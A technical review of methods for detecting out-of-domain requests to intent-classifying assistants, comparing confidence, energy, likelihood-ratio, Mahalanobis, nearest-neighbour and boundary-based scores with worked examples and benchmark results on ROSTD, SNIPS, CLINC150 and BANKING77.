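For the two requests at the start of this section, with logits of (4, 1, 0) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.9), the entropies are 0.27 and 1.09. The maximum for three intents is log 3, or 1.10. Ranking requests by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to a uniform distribution, because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, equals log K − H when the second distribution is uniform.

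But a uniform distribution is the wrong reference when some intents are much more common than others, as in ROSTD. The score from Gangal and colleagues that did well on both test sets uses the intents' shares of the training data, R(y), instead:

S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) log (p(y | x) / R(y))

Suppose 80% of the training requests are transfers, 10% are balance requests and 10% belong to a third intent. A request with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for these intents has fairly high confidence, but its divergence from the training shares is zero, so it gets the highest possible OOD score. A request with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the same confidence but a divergence of 1.46, because something in its text must have shifted the prediction toward balance.

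The following results are for ROSTD, with a recurrent network as the classifier. Both measures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| OOD score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.75 | 100.00 |
| Softmax confidence, τ = 1000 | 76.94 | 60.48 |
| Divergence from equal shares | 76.86 | 60.15 |
| Divergence from training shares | 95.78 | 21.31 |

An FPR@95 of exactly 100% in every run suggests tied scores. If the classifier gives more than 5% of the OOD sentences a probability that the computer rounds to 1, those sentences all score zero, and any threshold low enough to catch 95% of OOD sentences rejects everything. A high temperature keeps such scores apart, which is probably part of why it helps.

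Intent frequencies matter far more than temperature here. When Gangal and colleagues merged ROSTD's detailed intents into three broad ones, using each intent's share of the training data as the reference distribution, instead of equal shares, again raised the AUROC, from 79.05 to 93.47. On SNIPS, where the intents are balanced, the two references are nearly the same, and a high temperature added less than a point.

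Plain softmax confidence can do much better than 70.75. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) used it to reach 92.13 on ROSTD with only five training examples per intent. They used RoBERTa, which is pretrained on a large amount of English text. They also drew the same number of examples for each intent, which removed the imbalance that hurt the earlier classifier. Their experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

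### The energy score

The energy score goes back to the logits before softmax:

S(x) = −τ log Σ_y exp(z_y / τ)

Most researchers set τ to 1. Some papers, such as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), leave out the minus sign, so a higher value means a more familiar input. With the minus sign, logits of (4, 1, 0) give a score of −4.07 and logits of (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) give −2.14, so the second request again looks more out-of-domain.

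Softmax confidence, as shown earlier, stays the same when a constant c is added to every logit. The energy score falls by c, because log Σ exp(z_y + c) = c + log Σ exp(z_y). Adding 3 to each logit of the second request gives (4.2, 4.0, 3.9). Its confidence is still 0.39, but its energy score is now −5.14, so it looks more familiar than the request that the classifier confidently placed under transfer.

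That sensitivity could be an advantage, since it lets the score reflect when a request produces hardly any evidence for any intent. But *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every logit does not change the training loss either, even if the amount differs between requests. Training therefore never fixes a common baseline for the energy scores being compared with the threshold. If the score works, it is because training happens to produce larger logits for familiar inputs.

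In practice, energy often detects out-of-domain requests slightly better than softmax confidence. In the five-example experiments of Talur and colleagues, energy had an AUROC of 94.95 on CLINC150, against 94.08 for softmax confidence, and 93.92 against 92.13 on ROSTD. On SNIPS it was slightly worse, at 88.92 against 89.27. The results on ROSTD and SNIPS varied by three to six points between random draws of the training data, so only the CLINC150 difference is clear.

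A little algebra shows how the two scores relate. Since p_max = exp(z_max) / Σ exp(z_y), taking logarithms at τ = 1 gives

log Σ_y exp(z_y) = z_max − log p_max

The energy score thus combines the highest logit with the confidence. Counterintuitively, if two requests have the same highest logit, the one with the lower confidence looks more in-domain. Researchers sometimes use the highest logit alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the three scores on three image classifiers, and each score is the best on one of them, which gives little basis for choosing a score in advance.

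### A confidence threshold against an extra class

A team that does have OOD examples can train an extra class on them instead of setting a threshold. Larson and colleagues, whose recall figures for BERT on CLINC150 appear earlier, found nearly equal in-domain accuracy with the two methods.

| Method | In-domain accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class, 100 OOD training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
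| Extra class, 250 OOD training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |

The extra class outperformed the threshold with 250 training examples, but 100 were too few to represent every topic that users might raise. The threshold also benefited from OOD data, because Larson and colleagues chose it using a validation set that included 100 OOD queries.

The 52.3% recall understates how well softmax confidence can detect OOD queries. The validation set had 3,000 in-domain queries and only those 100 OOD ones, so a threshold chosen for its overall validation score probably rejects few queries. Talur and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier, trained on only five examples per intent, could catch 95% of CLINC150's OOD queries by softmax confidence at a false rejection rate of 25.2%. The two experiments differ in encoder and training data, but the comparison suggests that BERT's confidence could also have caught many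 more OOD queries if the threshold had been set to reject more queries, including supported ones.

With a confidence threshold, the OOD recall of weaker classifiers depended heavily on the training data. When Larson and colleagues halved the training data, recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0% for Rasa and from 28.3% to 6.0% for FastText. When they gave intents unequal numbers of training queries, between 25 and 100, Rasa and a support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) caught no OOD queries. BERT still caught 58.9% of OOD queries with the halved data and 52.8% with the unequal data.

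They also tried a two-stage system, in which one classifier separates OOD queries from in-domain ones and another assigns the intent. With 250 OOD training queries and an in-domain set reduced to 1,000, BERT caught 46.5% of OOD queries, and its in-domain accuracy fell to 94.4%. Adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the OOD training data, instead of reducing the in-domain set, restored accuracy to 96.0% but lowered OOD recall to 40.4%. Wikipedia sentences are quite unlike what people say to an assistant, so learning to reject them evidently did not help much with real requests.

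### Text likelihood and why it can mislead

Plain likelihood does not depend on intents at all. The language model learns to predict each word of the in-domain requests from the words before it, so the probability of a whole request x with words x_1 to x_n is the product

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

and the OOD score is −log p(x). A sentence about football should contain words that a model trained on banking requests finds improbable, so its score should be high.

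However, p(x) measures how probable the exact wording is. Each additional word multiplies p(x) by a number below 1, and rare words lower it more than common ones. A short out-of-domain remark made of common words can therefore have a higher p(x) than a longer request that the system supports.

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the likelihood from the language model Llama-7B, with newsgroup posts as in-domain texts and single sentences from film reviews as OOD. The AUROC was 0.8%, meaning that a review sentence almost always scored as more in-domain than a post. They attribute this to length, since the posts were much longer than the review sentences. Requests to an assistant differ less in length, and on ROSTD the same kind of score reached an AUROC of 96.0%.

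Irrelevant properties other than length can also affect likelihood. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a recurrent network on DNA sequences from known bacteria and tested it on sequences from unknown ones. Its likelihoods separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 62.6% and depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence. That proportion is a general property of a genome and gives little indication of whether a sequence contains the patterns typical of the known bacteria.

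### Dividing out the background

The remedy that Ren and colleagues proposed is to compare two models. The main model M learns from the in-domain data as they are. The background model B learns from copies with random changes, which destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics largely intact. Gangal and colleagues applied the idea to language. Both models predict one word at a time, so the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is a sum over words:

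log (p_M(x) / p_B(x)) = Σ_i [log p_M(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) − log p_B(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})]

Some words in a request are background words, such as "the" and "is", and the rest carry the meaning. If both models predict the background words equally well, the differences for those words are zero and the sum depends only on the meaningful words. On in-domain requests, M should predict these words better than the other model does, because M was trained on in-domain text with its patterns intact. A high ratio indicates an in-domain request, so the OOD score is the log ratio with its sign reversed.

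In the example below, the banking assistant supports "report my lost card" but not "how are you". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Word | p_M | p_B | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.39 |
| my | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| lost | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| card | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| how | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| are | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| you | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

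M assigns the card request a probability of 0.0008 and the greeting 0.001. Their plain OOD scores are 7.13 and 6.91, so the supported request looks slightly more out-of-domain than the greeting. Their log ratios are 8.99 and 3.22, which correctly rank the card request as more in-domain by a wide margin.

The cancellation is only approximate. Ren and colleagues assume that the background and the meaningful part arise independently, which is convenient but untrue of language. Random word changes also corrupt the context that a model uses to predict common words. In the example, "my" still contributes 1.61 because a random word often follows "report" in the background model's training data.

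To damage the text, Gangal and colleagues replaced each word with probability 0.5, which worked better than 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7. They drew the replacement from one of three distributions. Under the uniform distribution, every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. Under the unigram distribution, a word's chance is proportional to its frequency in the training data. Under uniroot, which they proposed, it is proportional to the square root of that frequency. If "my" occurs 900 times and "overdraft" 9 times, "my" is as likely as "overdraft" to be the replacement under the uniform distribution, 100 times as likely under unigram and 10 times as likely under uniroot.

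### A generative classifier

A plain language model ignores the intent labels. Gangal and colleagues also trained a generative classifier, which uses them. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x). A generative one estimates p(x | y), the probability of the text given the intent, along with p(y), the intent's share of the training data. It chooses the intent with the highest product p(x | y)p(y), and adding up those products gives the likelihood of the request:

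p(x) = Σ_y p(x | y) p(y)

If lost-card requests make up 20% of the training data and "report my lost card" has a probability of 0.004 under that intent, the intent contributes 0.0008 to the sum. The transfer and balance intents contribute almost nothing. The total is low when a request fits none of the intents, but fitting one well is enough to raise it.

The network is a recurrent language model that all the intents share. At each word, it appends a short vector representing the intent to its summary of the preceding words and predicts the next word from both. The intent labels seem to help the model learn which words belong together when data are limited, although in theory they add nothing, because an ordinary language model also estimates p(x).

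On ROSTD, the generative classifier did better than the plain language model on average over five runs, with or without a background model.

| OOD score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.42 | 18.92 |
| Language model, uniform ratio | 94.71 | 36.65 |
| Language model, unigram ratio | 93.62 | 42.16 |
| Language model, uniroot ratio | 96.35 | 20.10 |
| Generative classifier | 97.42 | 10.86 |
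| Generative classifier, uniform ratio | 97.67 | 13.71 |
| Generative classifier, unigram ratio | 97.87 | 10.55 |
| Generative classifier, uniroot ratio | 98.22 | 7.41 |

The labels account for most of the improvement. Moving from the language model to the generative classifier raised the AUROC by two points and removed over 40% of the false rejections at 95% OOD recall. The uniroot ratio then lowered the false rejection rate from 10.86% to 7.41%, which is about 300 fewer wrongly rejected requests among the 8,621 supported requests in ROSTD's test set.

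Ratios did not beat the corresponding plain likelihood on every measure in Gangal and colleagues' experiments, although they write that ratios "always outperform" it. For the language model, uniform and unigram noise both lowered the AUROC and roughly doubled the FPR@95, and even uniroot noise made the FPR@95 slightly worse. The ratios did improve other measures, including F1, in every case. The best noise also depends on the data, since unigram beat uniroot on SNIPS. A team without OOD examples to test on would have to guess which noise to use, and a wrong guess can give worse results than plain likelihood.

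### Which scores hold up in recent comparisons

Large language models have since made noised text unnecessary. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a pre-trained language model as the background model and a copy fine-tuned on the in-domain texts as the main model. The pre-trained model covers most ordinary language, so it represents OOD requests better than a model trained on scrambled banking sentences. On the same data splits, they also reran the older ratio of Gangal and colleagues and a distance-based detector that uses intent labels. The table shows AUROC in percent.

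| OOD score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama-7B | 96.0 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Gangal and colleagues' ratio | 98.1 | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| Ratio to pre-trained model, Llama-7B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 91.7 |
| Distance, with intent labels | 99.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

The new ratio leads the other label-free scores on all three datasets, and on SNIPS it even beats the detector that uses labels. On CLINC150 it trails that detector by more than six points. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues think this is because CLINC150 has 150 intents, so its labels carry much more information than those of SNIPS, with five supported intents, or ROSTD, with 13. That fits the results of Talur and colleagues, whose softmax confidence reached 94.08 on CLINC150 with five labelled examples per intent, more than the ratio achieved without labels. (The splits may differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

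*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* found the same pattern with a newer model, Gemma2-2B. The ratio had an AUROC of 97.3 on ROSTD and 97.5 on SNIPS, but only 86.6 on CLINC150. It outperformed the paper's own detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the same model's internal activity, on all three datasets. A version of Gemma2 with more than four times as many parameters scored slightly lower on CLINC150, at 84.9, so using a larger model does not clearly improve the result.

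The ratio assumes that OOD texts are ordinary language, to which the pre-trained model assigns high probability. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on spam text messages, many of which contain deliberate misspellings, and it scored 86.6, compared with 96.0 for plain likelihood. It might also do poorly when users' requests to an assistant are full of typing errors.

Short questions were even harder. For a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 13.0 at telling general yes/no questions from mathematical ones, far worse than chance. Having the model write an answer and computing the ratio on that answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 75.1. The same method gave 13.1 for a model specialised in law. A ratio that works very well on one assistant's requests can evidently fail on another's, and this failure can't be predicted from the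 in-domain data.

Softmax confidence also has an uneven record. *DROID* (2025) calls such confidence rules "brittle", but Xu and colleagues still include the maximum softmax probability among their baselines in 2026. In Marín's 2026 experiments, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 96.3 on CLINC150's OOD queries, slightly above a distance score on the same encoder. On support tickets whose correct department was missing from the list of options, its AUROC was 51.4, barely better than guessing. It also reached only 59.6 on film reviews and newsgroup posts, which the distance score separated perfectly from in-domain requests. Softmax confidence can therefore fail on texts very far from the training data as well as on those very close to it.

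Marín proposes giving the answer "no option fits" a fixed energy of zero, which supplies the missing reference level. With the released model's encoder, this raised the AUROC from 71.1 for thresholded softmax confidence to 86.1. An ordinary extra class for "no option fits" reached 85.9. Unlike the softmax classifier, both alternatives were trained on lists from which Marín had removed the correct option, so most of the gain comes from those training examples and very little from the fixed zero.

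Classifier confidence can still help decide which requests to check with a second model. The variant by Zaera and colleagues sends only uncertain requests to a language model. This saves computation, but a request that the classifier gets confidently wrong never reaches the language model.

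## Scoring requests by distance from the supported intents

Softmax confidence measures how much better one intent fits than the others, so a request can get high confidence even when it resembles nothing in the training data. Distance scores measure how closely a request resembles the training data. An encoder turns every in-domain training request into a vector, and the system stores these vectors or a summary of them. It encodes each new request in the same way, and the further the new vector lies from the stored ones, the higher the OOD score. The encoder is usually the intent classifier without its last layer, so the score adds little computation.

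In "Open a joint account with my sister", the word "account" may move the vector towards the balance requests, while "joint" and "sister" move it in another direction. The classifier's last layer can ignore that second movement, but a distance score includes it. The method fails if the encoder has already discarded the difference between this request and the balance requests, and much of the research on distance scores is about training an encoder that keeps such differences.

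### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest summary is one mean vector per intent, with the distance to the nearest mean as the score. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike, although requests for the same intent vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

S(x) = min_y (h − μ_y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_y)

Here h is the request's vector and μ_y is the mean of the training vectors for intent y. C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the N training vectors spread around the means of their own intents:

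C = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates. The transfer intent has its mean at (0, 0), the balance intent has its mean at (4, 0), and C is diagonal with variances of 4 and 0.25. Requests at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the transfer mean, but the first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. From the balance mean they score 1 and 20, so their minimum scores are still 1 and 16. The second request scores higher because two units is four standard deviations along the second coordinate but only one along the first, which is common among in-domain requests.

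All intents share one covariance matrix, C, because estimating a separate one for each would take too much data. For vectors of 768 numbers, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and each CLINC150 intent has only 100 training requests. Very small datasets have too little data even for the shared matrix. With 15 intents and five examples of each, the vectors vary around their intents' means in at most 60 independent directions. C needs 768 to have an inverse, so it has none unless developers modify it.

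In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) reported the best results of their time with Mahalanobis distance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the in-domain intents and compared this score with softmax confidence from the same model.

| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR@95, softmax | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
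| CLINC150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 | 99.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 95.3 | 97.6 | 25.5 | 12.3 |

On CLINC150, the change in FPR@95 means about 216 fewer false rejections among 4,500 in-domain requests. The SNIPS figures depend heavily on which intents are held out, with FPR@95 standard deviations of 10 points for Mahalanobis distance and 22 for softmax confidence. The encoder also matters, since Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on SNIPS (87.1 against 93.7 AUROC) when a convolutional network replaced RoBERTa.

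The arrangement of RoBERTa's vectors may explain why it works so well. On CLINC150, fine-tuning put the 150 intent means at nearly right angles to each other and at nearly the same distance from the origin. Each request was close to the mean for its intent. In-domain vectors therefore occupy roughly 150 directions out of at least 768. An OOD request tends to differ from them in the remaining directions, where in-domain requests hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies the difference, as it magnified the second coordinate in the example. Podolskiy and colleagues did not find this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network.

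OOD requests that were close to a supported intent still caused errors. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". Another of its top errors was a labelling mistake in which "give me the weather forecast for today" was labelled OOD, although weather is a supported intent.

### Nearest neighbours and local density

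A mean describes an intent badly if the intent's requests form several separate groups. Nearest-neighbour scores instead use the distance from the new request to its k-th nearest training request. Developers often scale all vectors to length 1 first, so that only their direction affects the distance.

This works without any assumption about the shape of an intent, but the same distance can mean different things in different places. If all balance requests are nearly identical, a slightly different request is suspicious. If transfer requests vary widely, the same difference is normal. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Lin and Xu brought to intent detection, adjusts for this by comparing the density around a request with the density around its neighbours:

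1. For each training request B, find k-dist(B), the distance from B to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For the new request A and each of its k nearest neighbours B, take the larger of k-dist(B) and the distance between A and B. This is the reachability distance.
3. Divide 1 by the average reachability distance to get the density around A, and compute the density around each neighbour in the same way.
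4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density around A.

A result near 1 means A lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours', and a much higher result suggests an OOD request.

In an example with k = 2, the training requests lie on a line, with a tight intent at 0, 1 and 2 and a loose one at 20, 24 and 28. New requests arrive at 6 and 32, each 4 away from the nearest training request. Their distances to the second neighbour are 5 and 8, so a plain nearest-neighbour score rates the request at 32 as more out-of-domain. LOF rates the request at 6 as more out-of-domain because its density is much lower than its neighbours' densities. That request has reachability distances of 4 and 5 and a density of 0.22, while its neighbours have densities of 0.67 and 0.50, which gives a LOF of 2.6. The request at 32 has a density of 0.125 and its neighbours have densities of 0.167 and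 0.125, which gives a LOF of 1.2.

Density estimates from few neighbours are noisy. Ryu and colleagues tried a related score that uses only the nearest neighbour, and its equal error rate was 20.3%, compared with 7.0% for their autoencoder on the same sentence vectors.

*A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2020) compares LOF with distances to intent means, using the same type of recurrent encoder for both. The table shows F1 for the OOD class when 75% of intents are known.

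| Score | SNIPS | ATIS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 78.8 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| Euclidean distance to nearest mean | 82.9 | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean | 83.2 | 42.1 | 65.1 |

Xu, He and colleagues found that Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance both beat LOF and performed about equally well, whereas Podolskiy and colleagues found Mahalanobis distance far better than Euclidean. The encoders may explain the difference. Xu, He and colleagues trained theirs with a loss that already pulls the examples of each intent close together, which could leave less uneven spread for the covariance matrix to correct.

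LOF can also fail because of its threshold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, ran it on BERT vectors with settings from earlier work and no OOD validation data. Its macro-F1, averaged over three shares of known intents, was 83.1 on CLINC150 but 54.6 on StackOverflow. With a quarter of the StackOverflow intents known, its accuracy was 25.0%, about what a system would get by accepting every request and classifying the supported ones correctly. This low accuracy reflects the threshold more than how well LOF ranked the requests.

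A network can also learn the comparison itself. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) feeds the new request and a training request into RoBERTa together, and the network estimates whether they share an intent. The network is first trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With five examples for each of CLINC150's 150 intents, this gave an F1 of 75.3 for the OOD class, compared with 67.3 for nearest neighbours among separately encoded vectors. But it took 697 milliseconds per request instead of 16, because the network had to process the request with each of the 750 training examples. Using the faster method to pick 20 candidates first removed most of the delay and lowered F1 only to 74.7.

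### Large-margin training

Ordinary classifier training stops improving an example once the right intent is comfortably ahead, even if the intent's requests remain widely scattered. Lin and Xu replaced it with the large-margin cosine loss, which comes from face recognition. Each intent has a weight vector, and the loss uses only the cosine of the angle θ_j between the request's vector and the weight vector of intent j. For a request with the correct intent y, the loss is

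L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j)) ]

with a scale s of 30 and a margin m of 0.35. Suppose the cosine is 0.7 for the correct intent and 0.5 for the only other one. Without the margin, the correct intent has a probability of 0.998 and the loss is almost zero. With the margin, its cosine counts as 0.35, its probability is 0.011 and the loss is 4.5, so training continues to pull the request towards its intent and away from the other. (The formula printed by Gangal and colleagues subtracts m for every intent, which would cancel out in the softmax. They ran Lin and Xu's own code, so this is probably just a misprint.)

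Grouping each intent's requests more tightly should help because a detector can then recognize an OOD request at a shorter distance from them. On SNIPS with half of the intents known, the margin loss raised the F1 of LOF from 69.4 to 84.1. On ATIS the gain was never more than 2.3 points. Lin and Xu suggest that SNIPS intents are so different from each other that an ordinary classifier can separate them with crude features, while the margin loss forces it to learn better ones. The ATIS intents overlap, and pushing the supported ones apart does not move an unsupported request away from them.

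Later results make the SNIPS gain look like an exception. Xu, He and colleagues found that the margin loss changed the F1 of LOF on CLINC150 by less than a point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, using BERT, found that it raised the score on StackOverflow from 54.6 to 62.7 but slightly lowered the scores on BANKING77 and CLINC150.

### A boundary around each intent

The methods so far apply one threshold to every intent, which is awkward when some intents are compact and others spread out. The adaptive decision boundary (ADB) of Zhang, Xu and Lin gives each intent a sphere with its own radius. They first train BERT as an ordinary intent classifier and compute a centre c_k for each intent, the mean of its training vectors. They then keep the encoder's vectors fixed and learn the radii Δ_k. The system rejects a request that lies outside every sphere and assigns any other request to the intent with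 the nearest centre.

Each radius is log(1 + exp(a_k)), where a_k can be any number, so that the radius is always positive. The loss is the average gap between a training request's distance from its centre and the radius of its intent:

L = (1/N) Σ_i | ‖h_i − c_{y_i}‖ − Δ_{y_i} |

Training increases the radius for each request outside its intent's sphere, because the system would reject that request, and decreases it for each request inside, because spare room might let in OOD requests. Every request has an equal effect, so the radius settles at the median distance, where equal numbers lie inside and outside. If an intent has five training requests at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gaps between those distances and the radius add up to 11 at a radius of 3 (the median), 12 at a radius of 4 and 30 at a radius of 10.

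Taken literally, this would leave almost half of the training requests outside their spheres. A system that misses half of an intent's requests cannot have an F1 above 67 for that intent, yet Zhang, Xu and Lin report an in-domain F1 of 88.6 on CLINC150 and write that the spheres contain most in-domain requests. Something besides the printed loss must therefore let the spheres contain more requests at test time. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of BERT during training and could make the training distances larger than the test distances. The false rejection rate on in-domain validation requests would show whether a from-scratch implementation of the formula makes the spheres too small.

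Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*, object that each radius depends only on the intent's own requests. They add a second term that uses requests from the other supported intents. The radius shrinks if such a request lies inside the sphere or just outside it, and grows if the request lies far away. This method needs no OOD examples, but it assumes that the nearest supported intents indicate where unsupported requests will fall.

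*Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection* makes the same assumption. The method takes vectors from a general-purpose sentence encoder and learns a transformation that makes intents compact, with either the large-margin loss or the triplet loss, which requires a request to be closer to one of its own intent than to one of another. To set an intent's radius, it treats all the other intents as OOD and increases the radius step by step until a stopping criterion falls to zero. For K intents of equal size, the printed criterion works out as

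r = D_in + (D_out − D_in)/K

where D_in is the average distance of the intent's own requests from its centre and D_out is the average for all other requests. If these are 0.2 and 1.2, the radius is 0.30 with 10 intents and 0.21 with 100. Adding intents thus tightens the existing boundaries even if the old requests stay where they are.

Xu, Kang and Lü argue that one sphere per intent is too crude, because people phrase the same request in different ways. Their method encodes requests with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder of 22 million parameters that they leave unchanged, and splits each intent into two clusters with the K-means algorithm. Each cluster has a radius of

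r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its requests' distances from the cluster centre. The distance is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores correlations. The system divides a new request's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and rejects the request if even the smallest ratio is above 1. Separate models then classify the accepted requests.

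The table compares these methods with 75% of intents known.

| Method | BANKING77, OOD F1 | BANKING77, in-domain F1 | CLINC150, OOD F1 | CLINC150, in-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss with LOF | 58.5 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| ADB | 66.5 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 88.6 |
| Metric learning with boundaries | 73.1 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 92.3 |
| Multi-cluster boundaries | 86.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 66.3 |

The multi-cluster method has the highest OOD F1 and by far the lowest in-domain F1. On CLINC150 its overall accuracy was 79.8%, about seven points below the figure for ADB in the same comparison. Xu, Kang and Lü blame the models that classify accepted requests, and suggest replacing them. That may be right, but the boundary could contribute too. They set λ to 0.5 for CLINC150, and if the distances followed a normal curve, about 31% of training requests would lie outside their own cluster's radius. (Some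 of these would fall inside another cluster.)

The method also had an advantage over ADB because Xu, Kang and Lü used OOD validation requests to choose λ. They did not test a version with one cluster per intent, so it is unclear whether the second cluster helps.

The choice of encoder can affect results as much as the boundary rule. When the metric-learning method used Sentence-BERT instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, its OOD F1 on CLINC150 fell from 78.4 to 71.4, a bigger change than the 5.5 points separating the method from ADB. Since ADB uses BERT, the table doesn't establish which boundary rule is better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing eleven methods on the same BERT model. ADB had a higher average macro-F1 than all nine older methods on all three datasets. Their refinement of ADB, which gives more weight in training to requests that lie almost as close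 to a second intent as to their own, added 0.6 to 1.7 points.

### Contrastive training and what compact intents lose

Contrastive training works on pairs of requests instead of weight vectors. For a training request with vector z, it takes another request z⁺ with the same intent and several requests z⁻ with other intents, all scaled to length 1, and minimises

L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

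The product z·z⁺ is the cosine between the two vectors, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences between cosines. "Send 200 euros to my landlord" and "pay Anna back for dinner" both belong to the transfer intent, so training pulls their vectors together and pushes the vector for "how much is in my account" away from both. With τ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.8 for the matching pair and 0.6 for a single non-matching pair, the loss is 0.13. If the second cosine falls to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002. Liu and colleagues select several requests with the same intent at a time and pull every pair among them together, which also limits the influence of intents with many examples.

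The objection to all such training is that it teaches the encoder to discard information that does not help distinguish the supported intents. If the bank supports only one task that involves opening something, the encoder may not learn to represent what the customer wants to open. It can then place an unsupported request for a joint account in the middle of a supported intent's compact cluster, where no boundary around the cluster will exclude it.

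*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) gives evidence of such a loss, though for far OOD texts. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on the in-domain classes rose while the AUROC for texts with a different style or source gradually fell. It also became harder to tell from a sentence's vector how long the sentence was or whether two of its words had been swapped. The two declines could have a common cause, so they do not prove that the detector needed the lost features. Regularisation, which is meant to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, did not easily solve the problem.

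### Whether to fine-tune the encoder

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used RoBERTa without any training on the in-domain texts. The table shows AUROC in percent for Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the in-domain classes.

| In-domain and OOD texts | Mahalanobis, not fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Neighbours, not fine-tuned | Neighbours, fine-tuned |
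|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, CLINC150 queries | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Long film reviews, short film reviews | 99.6 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 86.5 |
| News stories, unseen news categories | 55.0 | 87.7 | 81.6 | 92.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the encoder separated newsgroup posts from assistant queries perfectly, which is unsurprising because the two look so different. On unseen news categories, the only near-OOD test, Mahalanobis distance performed barely better than chance before fine-tuning, which raised its score by 33 points.

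The film reviews are a special case because both sets express the same two opinions, positive and negative. The "OOD" reviews therefore belong to supported classes, and only their source is new. The untouched encoder's score of 99.6 suggests that it may reject supported requests because of how customers write them.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the results to how the vectors cluster. Before fine-tuning, each corpus forms its own cluster, far from the others. Fine-tuning splits the in-domain cluster into classes, and OOD texts end up in the spaces between them. This makes OOD texts harder to detect if they come from a different corpus, but easier if they were originally inside the in-domain cluster. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. Their results don't show whether contrastive training does better than ordinary training on near OOD texts, because all eight figures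 in the news experiment are identical for the two methods, which looks like a copying error.

This also explains why Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped. CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS all contain short requests to an assistant, so a detector cannot identify the OOD requests by differences between corpora.

The few-shot experiments in *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* show both effects on CLINC150. With all 150 intents and five examples of each, fine-tuning a sentence encoder raised the F1 of the OOD class from 54.5 to 67.3. With only the 15 banking intents, where most of the same OOD queries are far from anything supported, F1 barely changed (92.2 before and 91.7 after). Fine-tuning still raised in-domain accuracy in banking from 64.4% to 78.4%, which is reason enough for most teams to do it.

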